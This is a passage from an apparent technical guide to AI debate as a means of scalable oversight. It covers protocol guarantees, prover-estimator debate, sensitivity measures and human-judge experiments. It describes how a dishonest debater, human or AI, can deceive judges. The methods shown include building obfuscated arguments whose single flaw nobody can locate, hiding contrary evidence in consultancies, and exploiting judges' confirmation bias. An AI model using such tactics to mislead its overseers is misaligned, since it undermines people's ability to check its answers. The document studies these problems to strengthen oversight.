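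Bob can stop the debate at any step if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The verifier then collects r human answers to that question. Alice loses if the share of yes answers differs from her figure by 1/(4d) or more, where d depends on K, and otherwise she wins. If Bob never stops her, the result of the last step is the verdict. In the caffeine review, Alice might leave out a study and give a probability of three quarters that a person would find a clear methodological flaw in it. If Bob objects, raters read the study, and Alice wins if the share who find such a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

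The published protocol sets d = 150K, rounded up, and r = 192 d² log 100. The logarithm is natural, since the proof uses a bound of the form e^(−x), so log 100 is about 4.605. For K = 1, d is 150, the tolerance is 1/600, or 0.17 percentage points, and r is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million. If Alice says 75%, the raters' share has to fall between 74.83% and 75.17%. At one minute per answer, settling one disputed step would take 166 people a year of full-time work, and assessing a study takes longer than a minute. For K = 10, r is about two billion.

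Even then, the theorem gives the correct side only a 60% chance of winning. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority result would raise this to 99%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not intend these constants as a recommendation. They also wrote a version of the proof that software can check, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*. It uses different constants, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust that version. The software confirms that the protocol is correct under its assumptions, but it does not check whether real raters satisfy them.

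A rough calculation for K = 1 gives a more realistic number of about 540 independent answers, enough to estimate the share of yes answers to within five percentage points with 98% confidence. Suppose Alice loses if her figure is more than ten points away from the raters' share. If she is within five points of the true share, she passes about 98% of the time, and if she is more than fifteen points off, she fails about as often. By staying within fifteen points on every question, she can raise the plan's probability of a yes from one third to at most 48%, so a majority of repeated debates would still give the right answer. Once K exceeds about 1.1, the same errors could push that probability above 50%. For K = 10, every tolerance has to be ten times smaller, which takes a hundred times as many answers.

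So the theorem is a poor guide to how many raters to hire, but it does show that the number depends on K and not on the length of the plan. With the published constants and K = 1, a designer would need fewer human answers to carry out the whole plan, with one answer per question, unless it contained more than about 20 million questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their protocol saves work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the plan's length. A designer could therefore estimate K before hiring anyone, by running the plan many times on predicted answers, shifting the probabilities by a percentage point or two, and measuring how much the result changes.

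### Counting bits and counting minutes

*Debate is efficient with your time* defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the input and the transcript combined, to decide correctly against any dishonest debater. The computation here is a circuit, a network of gates that each take two bits and return one. For example, an AND gate returns 1 only if both its inputs are 1.

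Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, then Alice's values for the gate's output and two inputs. In a circuit with s gates, the number takes log₂(s) bits and each value takes one, so the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. For 2^20 gates, about a million, that is 23 bits, and doubling the number of gates adds one more.

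The debaters could instead trace a path from the output back to a single input, taking turns to choose the branch. The judge then reads one bit per layer of gates and one more at the end. For a shallow circuit, this is less to read than in cross-examination, but if a million gates lie in a thousand layers, the judge reads 1,001 bits along the path, compared with 23 in cross-examination.

Cross-examination also works on the judge's own reasoning. When a polynomial-time judge can decide a debate, the judge's calculation can be written as a circuit. Alice fills in every gate, Bob points to one, and the judge checks that gate without reading the rest of the debate. The size of the circuit is at most some power of n, the length of the input, so its logarithm is at most a constant times log n, written O(log n). The judge can therefore decide any question in PSPACE by reading only O(log n) bits.

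*Debate is efficient with your time* proves that the questions a debate can decide when the judge reads only O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed sheet of hints for each input length. A judge who reads so few bits can behave in only a limited number of ways, so the hints can include a table of feasible size that lists them all.

If every bit of an n-bit input can matter, the judge needs at least log₂(n) queries, which is about 20 for a million bits. The upper limit depends on the circuit. For a million-bit input, it is 43 bits with n² gates and 63 with n³, which are still small numbers. Twenty is therefore a minimum, although the paper concludes that around 20 queries are enough for an input of this size, however complex the problem.

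The paper also claims that the human effort required grows with log n. This is harder to accept because the model contains no human judgement. Of the 23 bits in the example, 20 are an address that software can look up, and the other three only require checking an AND or an OR. The paper lists the effect of adding human judgement as an open problem.

Suppose one gate is replaced by the question of whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. The rater's answer is one bit, but she has to read the study first. A 10,000-word study is roughly 480,000 bits and takes 50 minutes to read at 200 words a minute. Increasing the number of studies in the review from 1,000 to 2,000 adds one bit to the address and no time for her, while doubling the length of the disputed study adds 50 minutes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model her workload more closely, because their verifier's time grows with the length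 of the question. But length does not measure difficulty, since half a page of proof can take longer to check than ten pages of dates.

The result also assumes that the debaters are all-powerful and know the judge's circuit, but nobody knows the circuit of a human rater. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) instead assumes that the verifier is unknown and reveals one verdict per round, and it measures success by the number of mistakes.

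A designer should plan rater time in minutes per leaf question and measure it with real raters. The same trial can show whether the debaters give raters enough to read, if one group sees only the passages Bob listed for the disputed step and another sees the whole study. If 30 of 40 raters call the study sound after reading the excerpt, but only 18 of 40 do after reading all of it, the excerpt leaves out something that matters. Showing more of the study would help, but raters would need more reading time per question.

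## Carrying a person's answer back up to the main claim

Suppose the rater reads the whole study and calls it sound. She has answered one leaf question, but the debate is about a much larger claim. In cross-examination, her answer decides the debate because Bob chose to attack this step. If Bob can't find the bad step, the same answer may give the judge almost no evidence about the main claim. The strength of that evidence depends on the rule that connects the parts to the whole and on how the debaters chose the part the rater saw.

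### Decompositions and aggregators

A decomposition breaks a claim into smaller claims whose answers together settle it. Alice can break each of these down again, level by level, until she reaches leaf questions that a person can answer directly. If every claim has 99 parts and there are three levels, the full tree has 99³, or 970,299, leaves. Alice only has to produce the branch under dispute, so nobody writes out the full tree.

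The aggregator is the fixed rule that turns the answers to smaller claims into an answer to the larger one. In the framework of Li and colleagues, everyone agrees on it before the debate starts. It must give the right answer to the larger claim whenever the answers to the smaller ones are right, and a person should be able to see easily that it does. The aggregator can also reject a decomposition, in which case the debater who proposed it loses. If it couldn't, Alice could break the claim about wages into 99 true statements about the weather. A person's judgement therefore matters for the link between the smaller claims and the larger one, as well as at the leaf.

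The simplest aggregator is AND, which returns yes only if every part is yes. A mathematical proof works like this, since one false step makes it invalid. If one of 99 yes answers is wrong, AND gives the wrong result. A majority vote can tolerate some errors, because changing one answer when 66 of the 99 are yes leaves 65, which is still a majority. Aggregators can also combine strengths that people assign to arguments, but the theory here uses only yes and no.

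### A long argument with a flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano gave human debaters physics problems about topics such as icebergs and a ball on a string. They found that the dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, with a fatal error that neither debater could locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong, but could only say that each step had a small chance of containing the error.

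A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it has prime factors smaller than itself, but finding them is far too hard. A dishonest debater who denies that it has any can pick a number X and claim that there are no such factors below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number.

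Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and claims both that A is true and that A implies F. If A is false, her first claim is false, and the second is true because a false statement implies anything. If A is true, the second claim is false because F is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and even Alice doesn't know which. She can split each claim again in the same way. After ten rounds, she has 1,024 leaf claims, exactly one of which is false.

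Suppose a person checks one leaf at random and finds it true. This result was certain if the argument is honest and had a probability of 1,023 in 1,024 if it is obfuscated. A judge who started at 50% should therefore raise her probability that the argument is honest to only 50.02%. To reach 95%, she would need about 970 of the 1,024 leaves to be checked and found true.

The calculation gets worse if people make mistakes. If a rater gives the wrong answer to 1% of leaf questions at random, even a no is weak evidence, because it is far more likely to be a mistake than a sign of the real flaw. It should raise the judge's belief that the argument is obfuscated from 50% to only 52%. Barnes and Christiano saw signs of this in honest arguments too. In two that they partly wrote out, at around 30 claims each, the largest disagreement at any leaf was between a probability of about 100% and one of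 96%. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, so a judge can't simply reject all such arguments. *Debate is efficient with your time* avoids the problem by assuming an all-powerful Bob who always finds the bad step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with realistic debaters, we can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. This requires the argument either to be small enough or to stay correct unless it has many flaws. Two later protocols rely on arguments of the second kind.

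### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice is the prover, who breaks claims down, and Bob is the estimator, who says how likely each part is to be true. At the start, Alice answers the main question and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. As set out in the July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, each round then goes as follows:

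1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the smaller claims.
3. Software draws one combination using Bob's probabilities and applies the aggregator, which returns 1 or 0. If Alice said "too low", she earns this result minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she earns the reverse, and if she said "about right", nothing. Bob's reward is always the negative of hers.
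4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, which becomes the current claim in the next round, with the probability Bob has just given it.

Suppose Bob gave a claim a probability of 0.3. Alice said this was too low and broke the claim into three parts, with a majority vote as the aggregator. If Bob now gives each part a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, the majority is yes with probability 0.972. This contradicts his original estimate, and Alice earns the difference, 0.672, on average, before the scaling described below. Calculating this doesn't require knowing whether the claim is true.

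A person answers a question only in the last round, and the answer replaces Bob's estimates. Alice has to supply the evidence for that question without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't adapt it to what she said earlier. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes the first version, in which the judge also checks in every round that Bob's estimates are consistent. Under the revised rules, the aggregator does this instead.

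The rewards grow by a factor ρ from one round to the next. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the consistency checks have weights of 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the human answer has a weight of 1, which is 64 times that of the first check. Because the rewards grow this way, if Bob lies at the start and returns to the truth later, Alice gains more when he is caught than she lost in total before.

Obfuscation no longer helps a dishonest debater under these rules. Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten parts joined by AND, one of which is false, and nobody knows which. Bob says that exactly one part is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This gives every part a probability of 0.9 and the whole claim a probability of 0, so his estimates are consistent. Alice will probably pick a part that is true, and Bob's estimate for that part is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again at the next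 level, he is off by 0.01.

But a dishonest Bob can say the same thing about ten parts that are all true. He is then completely wrong about the main claim but only slightly wrong about each part, so Alice has little to gain by pointing at any of them. The protocol therefore needs a stability condition. Suppose each part has a probability of at most ε of getting the wrong answer. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε and however the wrong answers are correlated, the aggregator gives the wrong result with a probability of at most ρ × ε. For the ten true parts, an ε of 0.1 is enough to make the result wrong every time, so ρ is at least 10.

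The paper proves that if Alice can answer every part correctly and the decomposition is ρ-stable, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob, where d is the number of levels. It also proves that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can limit her average reward to at most that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an Alice who is always right earns at least 1/256, and one who is right 80% of the time can be held to at most 0.8/256 plus the error. The gap between these bounds is less than 0.001, so training has to detect a very small difference.

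Only the guarantee for an honest Alice needs stability. If the only decomposition she can find is unstable, she may lose even with a correct answer, but a dishonest Alice still can't gain on average. The definition of stability in the paper's first version caused an error in the main theorem, which three of its authors later found and fixed.

The proof also limits how many parts a claim can have. Bob has to assign a probability to every combination of answers, and the bound on his computation grows by a factor of 2^(3q) for q parts. That factor is 512 for three parts, about a billion for ten, and about 10^89 for 99. The paper treats q as a small constant, so the proof has no practical use for a single vote over 99 papers.

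### Measuring how easily the outcome flips

Li and colleagues found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In it, Alice answers every part, and Bob picks one part at random to examine further. Bob needs to know how often to pick each part, but not which answers are false.

Suppose a claim holds if the data are genuine and at least two of three studies support it, and Alice says yes to all four parts. Her conclusion would change if she reversed her answer about the data, or her answers about any two of the studies. A sensitive block is a set of answers like these that would change the outcome if all of them were reversed.

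Fractional block sensitivity, also written ρ, measures how many such blocks fit into the argument. We give each block B a weight w_B of zero or more, so that the weights of the blocks containing any given part add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight possible under this limit. In the example, the data get a weight of 1 and each of the three pairs of studies gets ½, so the total is 2.5. If the weights had to be whole numbers, the total would be only 2, from the data and one pair.

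Finding this maximum is a linear program, and every linear program has a "dual" with the same optimal value. Here, the dual gives each part i a weight t_i of zero or more and minimises the sum of the weights, provided that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The solution is 1 for the data and ½ for each study, which again adds up to 2.5.

Bob picks each part with a probability equal to its share of the total weight, which is 40% for the data and 20% for each of the three studies. If the data are fake, he has a 40% chance of picking them, and if two studies are bad, he has the same chance of picking one of those. If he picked all four parts equally often, Alice could fake the data with only a 25% chance that he would check them.

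For any aggregator, if Alice's answer to the larger claim is wrong, correcting all her false answers to the parts would change the outcome, so those false answers form a sensitive block. The block has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so Bob picks from it with probability at least 1/ρ.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support the assumption. At least 17 of these answers have to be wrong to bring the count down to 49. There are more than a quadrillion ways to choose 17 papers out of 66, but the papers are interchangeable, so the dual gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17. The sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues work with fractions of the literature and round this to 4. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single wrong answer is enough to bring the count down to 49, so each paper gets a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 50.

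| Aggregator and Alice's answers | Fewest wrong answers that reverse the outcome | Sensitivity | Bob's chance of picking a wrong answer if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 99 of 99 yes | 50 | 2.0 | At least 51% |
| Majority, 66 of 99 yes | 17 | 3.9 | At least 26% |
| Majority, 55 of 99 yes | 6 | 9.2 | At least 11% |
| Majority, 50 of 99 yes | 1 | 50 | At least 2% |
| AND, 99 of 99 yes | 1 | 99 | At least 1% |

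### From the first sub-claim to the leaf

Before the debate, the designer sets a limit on the sensitivity, ρ. At each level, Alice breaks down the current claim and answers every part. She loses at once if the aggregator doesn't turn those answers into the answer she is defending. Bob then calculates the sensitivity. If it is above the limit, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob draws one part at random and the debate moves to that part. At the bottom, a person answers the leaf question, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

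If Alice's main answer is false, each draw has a probability of at least 1/ρ of landing on another false answer. Over d levels, the person ends up with a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, this lower bound is 1/64, so one run is weak evidence, but 191 runs have at least a 95% chance of catching a false claim. At a minute per answer, 191 leaf questions take just over three hours, while all 970,299 leaves would take about 16,000 hours.

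A person's answer therefore counts for much more when it contradicts Alice, because the main claim then fails. When the answer agrees with her, a judge who started out 50% confident in the main claim should move to at least 50.4%, and only after 191 such answers can the judge be about 95% sure.

That rule is too strict for raters who make mistakes. If they answer 1% of leaf questions wrongly at random, an honest Alice wins all 191 runs only 15% of the time. A designer could instead hold about 800 runs and let Alice lose only if more than a dozen go against her. An honest Alice would then lose about 5% of the time, and a dishonest one would win about 5% of the time. The theorem doesn't include this correction because it assumes a person who is always right. The correction also works only if the raters' mistakes are independent.

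The limit on ρ determines which true claims can win. With a limit of 4, Alice needs at least 66 of the 99 papers. With a limit of 10, she needs only 55, but reaching 95% takes about 3,000 runs. If the true count is 50, an honest Alice loses under either limit. A designer can measure how often this happens by using questions with known answers and counting how often a correct Alice loses at the sensitivity check, before the debate reaches a leaf.

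### What each protocol guarantees

The two protocols cover the same problems, because a decomposition is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the correct answers is at most ρ. Their guarantees for those problems differ.

Prover-estimator debate guarantees accuracy on average over a set of questions. The guarantee involves a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, here Alice, commits to a strategy and the other responds as well as possible. If training comes close enough to such an equilibrium, Alice answers more than 95% of the questions correctly for a suitable setting of the error terms. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that setting allows at most one question in 25,600 to have an unstable decomposition, and at most one in 25,600 to have a part that Alice can't answer. The wrong answers could all concern the same kind of question.

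The protocol of Li and colleagues gives a worst-case guarantee for each question separately. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other debater does. An honest Alice always wins, and Bob's method of drawing parts works against every possible lie. In the Stackelberg case, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so he has to keep up with her during training. The 2026 paper on prover-estimator debate recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

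Bob's abilities matter less in the newer protocol too. A reader commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the proof assumes debaters with similar abilities, and that the result won't hold if Alice is a much stronger model. Li and colleagues' protocol only requires Bob to understand the structure of the argument well enough to calculate the weights.

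For a single decision, such as whether to rely on the wage report, the worst-case guarantee is more useful. In training, its advantage is smaller, since a lie may lower Alice's chance of winning a given run by only 1/64. Both results are theoretical, and neither paper trains debaters.

### Why more clever questioning doesn't help

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn what people think is to ask them. They combine an honest Bob and the judge into a single checker, show it the entire tree, and let it exchange unlimited messages with Alice. The checker may look up m human answers, choosing each one based on the earlier ones.

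Suppose the tree has d levels and every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Some sensitive block of leaves then receives at most 1/ρ^d of the checker's questions. If people gave the opposite answers on that block and the same answers everywhere else, the main claim would change from true to false, but a checker that collects m answers would detect the change with a probability of at most m/ρ^d. To be right 95% of the time with either set of answers, the checker needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d answers, which is 58 for ρ = 4 and three levels. The 191 runs are about 3.3 times this minimum.

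The bound counts Bob's predictions of human answers as well as the answers people actually give. Cross-examination can therefore still require only one answer from a person, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 leaves themselves.

The proof also requires the leaf questions to be different, because if they were all the same, one answer would settle everything. And it requires human judgement to be a black box, so that people's answers on one block can change while all the others stay the same. People's real answers are usually related. An economist who accepts 30 papers that use a certain method will probably accept the next one, and a protocol that could rely on such patterns might need fewer questions. Chen and colleagues show that in an extreme case, where the answers follow a polynomial of low degree (a very regular kind of formula), the verifier needs only one of them.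 Li and colleagues think it implausible that such methods would carry over to human judgement, but leave open whether some weaker assumption could help.

### Questions without a stable decomposition

A long argument is unstable if it needs every step to be correct. Mathematical proofs are like this, and so is the claim that every passage of a 10,000-passage contract is correct, which has a sensitivity of 10,000. If Alice instead claims that the contract is faulty because of passage 40, the only way to reverse her conclusion is to show that passage 40 is fine, so the sensitivity is 1. Debate can therefore confirm a specific fault in a contract much more easily than it can confirm that there are none.

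Chen and colleagues suggest redundancy as a remedy, such as rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. If a claim has ten parts joined by AND and each answer has a 5% chance of random error, getting three answers to each part cuts the chance of rejecting a true claim from 40% to 7%. But the sensitivity rises from 10 to 15, because a dishonest Alice now needs two false answers out of 30, and Bob is less likely to pick one of them than he was to pick one out of ten. This kind of redundancy protects against careless raters but not against a debater who chooses where to put the lies.

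Replacing AND with a majority vote would lower the sensitivity, but it would also accept a proof with only 66 of its 99 steps correct. Stability has to come from the subject itself, as it can when many studies address the same question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests software as another example, since Alice can support her code with many tests instead of a line-by-line argument. For mathematical claims, it suggests asking the debaters for proofs that a computer can check, and keeping debate for the rest.

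Some knowledge may not fit either approach. In the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes gives the example of a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing any human translations. It may translate a sentence correctly because of patterns across a huge amount of text, with no short list of reasons a person could check. Jacob Pfau proposes testing debaters on whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when the judge can't see the proof. The debaters would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and he says it is unclear what independent evidence would look like there.

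Nobody knows how common such questions are. Barnes doesn't think prover-estimator debate solves the physics examples from her original experiments, though she thinks it plausible that the honest debaters could have found more stable arguments by using more independent lines of evidence. In 2020, she and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no argument that is small or robust enough.

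A designer can measure how much Alice's leaf answers reveal about her main claim, for a particular kind of question, by running debates where the truth is known and comparing how often those answers pass the human check. If they pass 99% of the time when her main claim is true and 75% when it is false, a few dozen answers are enough to tell whether the claim is true. If the rates are 99% and 98.9%, people are spending their time checking answers that provide almost no evidence about the main claim.

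## Asking a person to judge a whole debate

In most experiments with human judges, the judge reads the debate, decides how much each argument counts, and gives a verdict on the main question. Nobody breaks the question into parts or agrees on a rule for combining the answers. The judge can therefore reach a verdict even when there is no stable way to break the question down, but there is no fixed rule for checking whether her verdict follows from what she read.

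Two early studies used questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. Michael and colleagues had one debater argue for the right answer and another for a wrong one. The debaters had read the story, and most were people, though some were GPT-4. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran similar debates between AI models only in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Both groups took their questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and kept only those that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and every reader with unlimited time got right.

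### What the judge can see and ask

The stories are about 28,000 characters long. The judge sees only the debaters' arguments and the verified passages they quote. Michael and colleagues allowed 750 characters per turn, including at most 250 of quotation. By the end of an average debate between people, the judge had seen 3.5% of the story, so she depended on the debaters to choose the right passages.

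Hiding the text from judges may be part of why debate helped. In earlier experiments by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, judges could skim the story for 90 seconds before reading one or two turns of debate, and the debate turns did not significantly improve their accuracy. Michael and colleagues suspect that those judges learned more from skimming than from the debaters' snippets. But Michael and colleagues' debates were also longer and let the judge ask questions, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

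A judge can also pick up clues that have nothing to do with the arguments. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write their turns, so the software showed the judge neither turn until both were finished. Leaving such a clue in makes judges look more accurate than they would be in real use.

In pilot debates without input from the judge, the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. They kept going back over points because they weren't sure whether they had satisfied the judge. Judges had basic confusions that nobody cleared up, and honest debaters often stopped too early because they overestimated how strong their case looked. Michael and colleagues therefore let the judge comment and ask questions after each round.

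Khan and colleagues tested whether such questions help. Some judges read a finished three-round debate, while others could question the debaters between rounds. Both groups were equally accurate. This surprised the researchers, because judges who ask questions can direct the debaters to whatever they are unsure about. One possible reason for the result is that a fixed number of rounds already prevents debaters from stopping too soon.

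If the judge's questions add nothing, the judge does not have to follow the debate live, and several people can read the same transcript. But the judges in these experiments had no information that the debaters lacked, so the result is a weak reason to remove questions when the answer depends on someone's preferences.

### When the debate ends

In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, the judge decided when to stop, and debates between people lasted 2.7 rounds on average. In 25% of the debates with a wrong verdict, the judge stopped after a single round. In another 8%, she stopped immediately after changing her mind. In both cases, the debaters could not respond to the reasoning that led to her verdict. There were only about two dozen wrong verdicts, so these two groups together contain about eight debates.

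Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations as an easy remedy, but they did not test it. Khan and colleagues used three rounds for everyone, partly to stop judges from ending debates too early. Three rounds are enough for a debater to make a claim, hear the criticism and defend it. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful.

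### Asking for a probability and scoring it

The simplest verdict is a choice between two answers. It's quick but treats a judge who is 51% sure like one who is 99% sure. If judges give a probability instead, the designer can see which verdicts need a second look. In the debates without questions from the judge, Khan and colleagues found that 65% of verdicts had a confidence of at least 75%, and 94% of those were right. Since overall accuracy was about 88%, roughly 77% of the less confident verdicts must have been right. A designer with money for a few extra judges should spend it on rechecking the less confident verdicts.

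Judges need a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a judge is 80% sure of an answer, and her pay is proportional to the probability she assigned to the correct answer. If she reports 80%, she expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the full payment. If she reports 100%, she expects 0.80, so this payment rule rewards exaggeration.

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a judge gets her best expected score only by reporting her true belief. One example is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability she gave to the correct answer. With logarithms to base 2, a perfect score is 0 and all other scores are negative. If she puts 0.8 on the right answer, she scores log₂(0.8) = −0.32. If she puts 0.8 on the wrong answer, she has left 0.2 for the right one and scores log₂(0.2) = −2.32. A judge who is 80% sure expects −0.72 if she reports 80%, −0.92 if she reports 95%, and −1 if she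 reports 50%.

Michael and colleagues used this score with a charge for extra rounds:

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here, p is the probability the judge finally gives to the correct answer, and t is the number of times she chose to continue. After two continuations, the scores in the example become −0.42 and −2.42. The penalty for continuing is the same whatever probability she reports, so she still does best by reporting honestly.

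The charge does affect when she should stop. Suppose she is at 80% and thinks another round has a three-in-four chance of moving her to 90% and a one-in-four chance of moving her back to 50%. Her expected score would rise from −0.72 to −0.60, a gain of 0.12, so she should continue because the charge is only 0.05. If another round would instead move her to 75% or 85% with equal chances, she would gain only about 0.01 and should stop.

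Judges often stopped too early anyway. Michael and colleagues think this may be because judging another round took time and effort, which their formula left out. They paid judges by the hour regardless of score, and used a leaderboard of average scores to motivate them. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement, in which participants received $4.50 for taking part and $0.50 more for a correct verdict. This bonus gives people a reason to pick the side they think is more likely to be right, but no reason to report their confidence accurately. To discourage skimming, the researchers set a minimum time for each turn. They also excluded 31 of the 400 participants for reading faster than 400 words a minute or failing a question about the story.

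Scores can reveal problems that accuracy does not. In consultancies with people as consultants, judges were right 74% of the time but scored −1.24 on average, worse than the −1 they would have scored by answering 50% at the start and leaving. Confident mistakes can bring the average below −1 even without a penalty for rounds, since a judge who always says 95% and is right 74% of the time averages −1.18. In debates between people, judges averaged −0.89.

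Judges are well calibrated if they are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% confident. Michael and colleagues found that judges of debates between people were overconfident when they reported at least 95% confidence, since only 88% of those verdicts were right. The judges in Khan and colleagues' debates, who could not report more than 95% confidence, were underconfident. A designer therefore has to measure her own judges' calibration on questions with known answers, and include a few such questions during real use, rather than apply a correction from someone else's study.

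### What caused the wrong verdicts

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people from New York University, 12 of them undergraduates on its debate team, to act as debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people and in 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that chance would produce about 4% of the time. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is not a significant difference. Skilled human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time when they argued for the wrong answer. GPT-4 was easier to catch when it did so, which made consultancy look safer than it was with skilled people.

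Khan and colleagues used stronger AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each turn, and a model that could not see the story picked the most persuasive. The researchers trained 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts. In the final test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers.

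Judges therefore chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. The researchers read the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories to find out why. A wrong verdict could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Share of wrong verdicts in consultancies | Share of wrong verdicts in debates |
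|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 74% | – |
| Judge trusted the consultant without plausible evidence | 14% | – |
| Correct debater or consultant chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
| Correct debater did not respond properly to the opponent | – | 26% |
| Quotations could not easily demonstrate the correct answer | 5% | 26% |
| Judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
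| Correct answer required a large inference | 4% | 14% |
| Debate was confusing even for an attentive judge | 1% | 9% |
| Judge relied on a mistaken intuition | 3% | 5% |
| Judge accidentally selected the answer she did not intend | 3% | 4% |

A judge in a consultancy hears only one side, so when quotations are missing, the judge can't tell whether there is no contrary evidence or the consultant is hiding it. Debate is supposed to solve this problem by letting an opponent quote that evidence, but most wrong verdicts in debates came from an honest debater who failed to do so. Michael and colleagues also found that the honest debater had used evidence poorly in 46% of their wrong debate verdicts.

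This suggests that better debaters would help, and human judges were less accurate when Khan and colleagues substituted two less persuasive models. But the table may overstate the debaters' share of the blame, because a researcher who knows the right answer and has the whole story can usually find a better quotation than the one a debater chose. Dishonest debaters would improve too, and their missed opportunities are harder to spot, because someone would have to invent a better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it.

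### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in the story experiments started with almost no opinion. Michael and colleagues recorded the judges' beliefs before the first argument, and in 91% of debates those beliefs were between 45% and 55%. On real subjects, people often start with a view that the debate has to overcome.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical ones. From 650 candidates, the researchers selected 34 people whose views on the disease matched the scientific consensus and 34 who were sceptical of that consensus. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence level, went through three rounds with GPT-4o in which they could ask questions, and then answered again. This produced 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

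Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies. Their general views were a weak predictor of whether they would assess a specific claim correctly. Before the debates, judges with mainstream views were right 64.2% of the time and sceptical judges 62.0%. A designer should therefore ask judges about the exact question under debate as well as their attitude to the subject.

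Debate helped judges with mainstream views keep correct answers. These judges switched from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15% of both debates and consultancies, but they switched from right to wrong in only 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. When a consultant argued against a correct answer, only 39.5% of these judges' verdicts stayed correct. Comparing accuracy before and after would show only the net change, so a designer should count the two kinds of switch separately.

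The evidence for sceptical judges is weaker. Their final accuracy was 69.0% after debates and 64.3% after consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate evens out the effect of prior belief, but their statistical test of this was also inconclusive. Debate did not clearly help judges who started out wrong and at least 70% confident. They corrected themselves in 33% of debates and 42% of consultancies, again without a significant difference.

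Judges' confidence also remained a poor guide to whether they were right. Rahman and colleagues assessed this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 for debates and 0.335 for consultancies. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so even after a debate, the judges' probabilities were only slightly better than that.

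### Judges who know what the AI answered

Real AI systems are usually right more often than the consultants in these experiments, and people know it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied how this knowledge affects people who check an AI system's answers. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants gave a probability before and after seeing GPT-4's answer, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. They knew that most but not all of the answers were correct, and the actual share was 75%.

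On average, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer after the research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research did help them a little. But many participants wrote that they had concluded the AI was right because they found nothing to contradict it. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs, can lead people to treat a failed search for contradictions as evidence that a claim is true.

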